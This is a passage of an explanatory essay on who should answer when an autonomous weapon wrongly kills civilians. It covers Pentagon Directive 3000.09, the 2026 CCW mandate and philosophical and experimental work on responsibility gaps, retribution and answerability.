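The United States' own policy already calls for much of what the group deleted. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calls for technologies and data sources that are transparent to the relevant personnel and that those personnel can audit and explain. It also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which include traceability and reliability. The department issued the current version in January 2023 and appears to have published no replacement. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 is a separate document.

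The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each attack. Weapons must go through realistic testing. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it should end the attack or get further instructions from an operator.

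The most useful part for accountability is a senior review, in which three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the military develops it and again before fielding it. Some defensive systems are exempt, but a munition that searches for launchers would probably not be. If it later hit a bus, investigators would know which officials had approved it and could ask what they knew about the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but investigators could also trace the waiver to the official who signed it.

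But the directive is an internal policy, so the passengers' families can't enforce it and the department's leaders can rewrite it. Still, it shows that an army can work with requirements like these, which makes it harder to argue that they are too vague or burdensome for a treaty.

### The November conference and the General Assembly vote

The group had recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse its text and decide what to do next. In October 2026, a month before the conference, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

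The majority had less influence in Geneva, where any one of 128 states can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states supported binding rules, and that seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

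On Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate". The group may recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

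Both reactions are reasonable. For the first time, the CCW's members have agreed to produce an instrument, and its drafters could restore traceability or widen the duty to investigate. But the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028, and armies will have released many more of these weapons by then.

States could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating in the General Assembly, which decides by vote. A treaty negotiated there would bind only the states that joined it, and those with the most autonomous weapons might not join. Only a committee voted in October, and the full Assembly votes separately on the committee's drafts. In 2025 it adopted more than 60 of them in one meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No record of a vote by the full Assembly on the 2026 resolution had appeared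 by early December. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will not oblige any state to negotiate.

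## Whether it matters if no one is to blame

In the hardest version of the bus case, everyone took proper care, and nobody deserves blame for the attack. People also die in bridge collapses and road accidents for which nobody is to blame. Few conclude from this that bridges and roads are unacceptable, though many would count the absence of blame against the weapon.

The philosopher Peter Königs takes a similar view of AI. He accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, but thinks "we need not be too concerned about them". Another philosopher, Champagne, replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this position contradicts itself. Nobody who understands the word "calamity" can say that a calamity happened and was not a problem, and he thinks the same is true of "responsibility gap". He argues that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it must be bad to be unable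 to.

Champagne is right if a gap is, by definition, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible. But Königs anticipated this reply and said that on such a definition he would deny that gaps exist. Being unable to assign responsibility also isn't always bad. A court loses nothing when it finds no culprit because there is none, just as a doctor loses nothing by finding no disease in a healthy patient. The families on the bus may still have lost something, but we can't work out what from a definition.

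### Respect for the victims

Sparrow held that someone must answer for each death in war, partly out of respect for the dead. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* explains how punishment can express this respect. An offender treats the victim as someone who doesn't matter, and other people affirm that the victim did matter by punishing the offender. The chapter argues that people can also affirm this without punishing anyone, for example by holding a funeral.

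The passengers' families may want to hear that the victims mattered from the army that killed them. A funeral seems a poor substitute, because the mourners never doubted it. Suppose a careful lorry driver hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Nobody should blame him, but if he checks that he was not at fault and drives on, the parents will rightly resent that. Even if no one is to blame, the army can send an officer to the families, acknowledge that its munition killed their relatives, and apologise.

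This concern therefore does not refute Königs's view, though the comparison with road accidents is imperfect. The child's parents probably use roads themselves and benefit from lorries, whereas the bus passengers gained nothing from the munition. The army therefore has more to explain than the driver does, but this does not make a careful commander guilty.

### The demand for punishment

People who have suffered a harm often want more than an apology. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues roughly as follows:

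1. When someone or something causes a serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of these harms.
3. Often, neither the robots nor the people behind them will deserve punishment.
4. People will therefore want to punish someone when there is nobody they can justly punish.

He calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*. He was writing about everyday robots, not weapons, and had no objection to their use.

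He supports the first premise with experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even when doing so left them worse off. In other experiments, people chose punishments according to how blameworthy the offender was, even if they said they cared more about deterrence. Punishing an organisation may not satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks to pay fines.

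Danaher concedes that a believer in retribution has no reason to object to the gap itself, since people may want someone punished, but "nobody who deserves punishment is going unpunished". Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the wish to punish cannot justify punishment when a robot causes harm and no one is clearly to blame. He thinks people should take responsibility for this wish, much as they might for an unconscious bias.

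The wish to punish someone can still do damage. Danaher fears that people will find scapegoats, or will lose trust in the courts and take revenge themselves. He gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed after the Second World War for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. In a war, grieving relatives may also blame every soldier on the other side, or every civilian.

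Ordinary accidents provoke the same anger. Relatives will probably accept that nobody was at fault more readily if they hear it from an inquiry that was free to blame someone. An army that investigates itself and keeps the findings secret gives them little reason to believe it, even when it is telling the truth.

### Experiments on blame

Danaher's argument depends on how people react when a machine does something terrible, and Sparrow expected them to be reluctant to blame it. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a story based on Sparrow's example. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. About half the readers learned that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the rest learned that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions.

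Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Of the 307, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

- **The bombing:** people thought it about equally wrong whoever flew the aircraft.
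- **The pilot:** they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but still rated it above the midpoint of the scale on average. In Japan, its rating did not differ significantly from the midpoint.
- **The general:** in all three countries, they held him more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human. Even so, he got less of the blame than the human pilot did.
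- **Pilot and general together:** average responsibility did not differ significantly between the two versions.

So people assigned about as much responsibility in total when a machine dropped the bomb, but they divided it differently. They put some of the blame on the machine, which almost no philosopher thinks can deserve it, and moved some to the general. This should worry an investigator, because blaming the machine could help a careless commander and blaming the general more could hurt a careful one.

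The participants read about a deliberate war crime, so the experiment can't show how they would react to a munition that mistook a bus for a launcher. Kneer and Christen see the results as support for Danaher, but they asked only about responsibility, not whether anyone should be punished. They also tested only one story, in three rich democracies.

In a larger survey, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied whether people would support such weapons at all. In January 2026, they asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. The uses differed in whether the AI helped to kill and how much people controlled it. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

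But people did not reject military AI in general. Across the six uses, the best predictor of support was whether respondents thought AI was beneficial, followed by how readily they favoured military force. A belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous killing. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised that people who saw more risk in AI supported its military use more. They suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

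These attitudes matter to a government that wants public consent, and they help to predict whom people will blame, but they do not determine who deserves blame. The general's guilt depends on what he knew about EMEX2 and what he could have done, and survey answers change neither. Things that should make no difference also affect people's judgments. Danaher cites one study in which people held a robot less responsible the less human it looked, and another in which they blamed a robot less if it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer could exploit this by giving a robot a face to draw blame away from the company.

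### Deterrence

The threat of blame gives people a reason to be careful, so people might be careless with a weapon if nobody can be blamed for the harm it causes. Königs answers that a manufacturer, programmer or operator whose negligence, recklessness or malice leads to harm is still blameworthy. Only careful people escape blame, and punishing them would not make them more careful. Similarly, a driver who knows that nobody will blame him for an unavoidable crash still has a good reason not to drive drunk.

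Champagne objects that carelessness does not affect what a truly autonomous robot does. Even a company run by morally perfect people, he argues, could not control its robot's decisions after releasing it. He compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are tiny cowboys that choose where to fly. A police officer who fires it may not be responsible for whom they hit.

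This objection applies only to machines with something like free will, as Champagne accepts. The munition is not one of them, because its designers can reduce its mistakes by testing it on more kinds of bus. Even with the cowboy bullets, the officer decides whether to fire a gun he knows he can't aim. Champagne himself thinks people can refuse to release such machines, so blame can still influence that decision.

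A more practical weakness of Königs's answer is that it requires investigators to tell careful people from careless ones. Suppose a contractor can save $2 million by skipping the tests on loaded buses. If it skips them, the munition is certain to hit a bus, and a court will fine the contractor $10 million if investigators can prove carelessness. If they can prove it half the time, the expected fine is $5 million, so the contractor will run the tests. But if they can prove it only one time in ten, the expected fine is $1 million, and the contractor will save money by skipping the tests.

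Weapons that people understand only after a failure make this problem worse, because a careless contractor can more easily pass for an unlucky one. The remedy is to keep better records of the tests and the attack. Punishing careful contractors as well would weaken the incentive to be careful.

The threat of blame also does little to limit how often an army uses a weapon, because deaths can add up over many attacks even if every commander is blameless. Crootof's war torts might do more, since the state would pay for each death.

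The handbook chapter points out that engineers can prevent a repeat by correcting the software, whether or not anyone deserves punishment. A correction can fix this munition's problem with buses, but it gives the next contractor no reason to look for a different fault before delivery.

### The need for an explanation

Investigators can explain a failure without blaming anyone. When an airliner crashes, official investigators normally try to find the cause and prevent another crash, and leave blame to the courts. Witnesses may speak more openly as a result. On this point, too, Königs seems right that the public need not lose anything when no one is to blame.

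An army can't know that no one is to blame for an attack until it has investigated, so it can't use a lack of blame as a reason to skip the explanation. The public also needs an explanation to decide what should happen next. Suppose every officer followed the rules, and the rules allowed one wrong strike per 100 attacks. Parliament might still decide that this is too many, but first it has to know what the limit was, who chose it and what it led to.

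The comparison with ordinary accidents is weakest if the engineers never find the cause. Engineers can usually discover why a bridge fell and build the next one differently. With an opaque weapon, they may be able to say only that the munition gave the bus a score of 0.93. The army would then have to explain why it used a weapon whose mistakes it might be unable to explain. It can answer that question, which is about its own decision.

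### Taking responsibility in advance

Another way to deal with a responsibility gap is to find someone willing to accept the blame. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that before an army uses autonomous weapons, a person of high rank, such as a president or general, sign a "blank check" accepting blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, however unforeseeable. Signing would be a condition of holding the office. If nobody was willing to sign, the army should not use the weapons.

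They do not endorse the weapons, and they acknowledge that their proposal resembles scapegoating. They think consent distinguishes the two, because the signatory knows the risk and gets the prestige of the office in return. They compare this with a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' misconduct even when nothing she did links her to it.

The proposal has practical advantages. Everyone would know whom to question, and a general who might go to prison would examine the tests more carefully. But the general would also have a strong motive to hide evidence that a munition had hit a bus. The people most willing to sign might be those who worry least about risk, or who expect their government will never prosecute them.

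Accepting punishment also can't make a person deserve it. Suppose a mother offers to serve her son's prison sentence, understanding what prison is like and under no pressure from anyone. Her consent might mean that she has no complaint if the court agrees, but the court would still be punishing an innocent woman. Likewise, punishing a careful general who signed the blank check would still be punishing an innocent person after the munition hits the bus.

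Champagne and Tonkens also appeal to informed consent in medical research, but a patient consents to risks to their own body. The general would agree to take the blame for harm to bus passengers who have not consented to the risk.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper defending "strict moral answerability", has put the objection as a dilemma. If the commander was at fault, she deserves blame whether or not she signed, and if she was not, blame is inappropriate even if she did sign. A defender might reply that signing can itself be reckless. That is true of a general who signs without asking about the tests, but the fault is then the failure to ask.

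Consent can justify some consequences less severe than prison. Champagne and Tonkens include loss of office among the possible punishments. A general can fairly accept her job on the condition that she resign if a weapon under her command kills civilians, even if she did nothing wrong. Prison is different because it follows a criminal conviction, which is a finding that she did something wrong.

Kiener proposes that people instead take on a duty to answer for the harm. They would owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repeat. He compares this to making a promise, which creates a duty simply because someone chooses to take it on. As Champagne notes, Kiener thinks people can take on this duty after the harm as well as before. Only those involved in developing or using the weapon can do so, because an apology from a stranger would mean little to the families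 and might insult them.

Suppose the contractor's chief engineer, who has no existing duty to the passengers' families, writes to tell them that her team built the target profile and promises to share what her team finds. If she then ignored their letters, she would wrong them in a way she would not have if she had never written. The families could also release her from the promise if they wanted no more contact, which gives them some control over what happens next.

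Kiener's proposal avoids punishing the innocent, but it can do less. The engineer might not volunteer, though an army could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. The army could also forbid her to discuss the software. The commander already has a duty to explain the release, so volunteering to explain it may add little. Families who want a culprit will not get one from a commitment to explain.

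The two proposals have since moved closer together. *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extended the blank check to all robots and called what the signatory accepts "moral answerability". Champagne and Tonkens still argue that people should accept it before anyone knows the outcome, and that this deters harm better than the alternatives. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener now argues that the real challenge is an abundance of responsible people, not a responsibility gap. The families might then receive letters from the commander, the engineer and a minister, each of whom can explain only part of what happened.

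### Ten deaths or fifteen

Suppose an army must choose between two weapons for the same missions over the next year. The autonomous one will wrongly kill 10 civilians, with nobody to blame, while the human-operated one will wrongly kill 15, with someone answerable for each death.

The strongest argument for the autonomous weapon is that five more people will live. If 100,000 civilians share the risk equally, the weapon lowers each person's chance of dying from 15 to 10 in 100,000. Before anyone knows who will die, each of them has a good reason to prefer the lower risk. A mother would have to care a great deal about the possibility of a trial to accept a 50% higher chance that her child will be killed.

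If "answerable" means that someone is guilty of each of the 15 deaths, the army would be choosing 15 wrongs over 10 accidents. Few people would want to replace 10 blameless road deaths with 15 caused by drunk drivers so that the police had someone to arrest. Guilt is useful only for what it leads to, such as restraint or reform.

The best argument for the human-operated weapon is that holding people answerable may save more lives later. Suppose it leads the army to correct its mistakes, so that wrongful deaths fall by 20% a year, while the autonomous weapon keeps killing 10 civilians a year. The human-operated weapon kills 15 civilians in the first year, 12 in the second and 9.6 in the third, when it becomes the safer of the two. Over six years it kills about 55, compared with 60 for the autonomous weapon. But if engineers can improve the autonomous weapon at the same rate without blaming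 anyone, it will kill about 37 over those six years.

Someone might also hold, like Sparrow, that an army must not kill unless a person can answer for it, regardless of how many lives are at stake. One test of this principle is a case where the human-operated weapon would kill 1,000 civilians instead of 15. Anyone who would then switch to the autonomous weapon accepts that saving lives can outweigh answerability, and disagrees with the weapon's defenders only about how many lives it takes.

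Several facts could change the choice:

- **The evidence for the figures.** If the 10 and 15 are last year's deaths, the difference may be luck. Even if the two weapons were equally dangerous and each death were independent, the autonomous one would account for 10 or fewer of the 25 deaths about one time in five. Since one strike can kill a whole busload, the real evidence would be weaker still.
- **How often the army attacks.** The autonomous weapon loses its advantage if the army uses it 50% more often than it would use the other one.
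- **What happens to the people who are answerable.** Heller's comparison with human mistakes is relevant here, because if nobody ever questions or disciplines the human operators, the army would be giving up five lives for very little.
- **What the state does about the 10 deaths.** If it investigates them, publishes the cause and pays the families, the autonomous weapon keeps most of what makes answerability valuable. If it does none of this, the families lose much more than a culprit.

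If the figures are reliable and the missions are the same, the army should choose the autonomous weapon and accept those duties to investigate, explain and pay. The figures would have to come from records that outsiders can check. Without such records, the army could not show that the 10 deaths were blameless, and some might have happened because somebody decided to skip tests.
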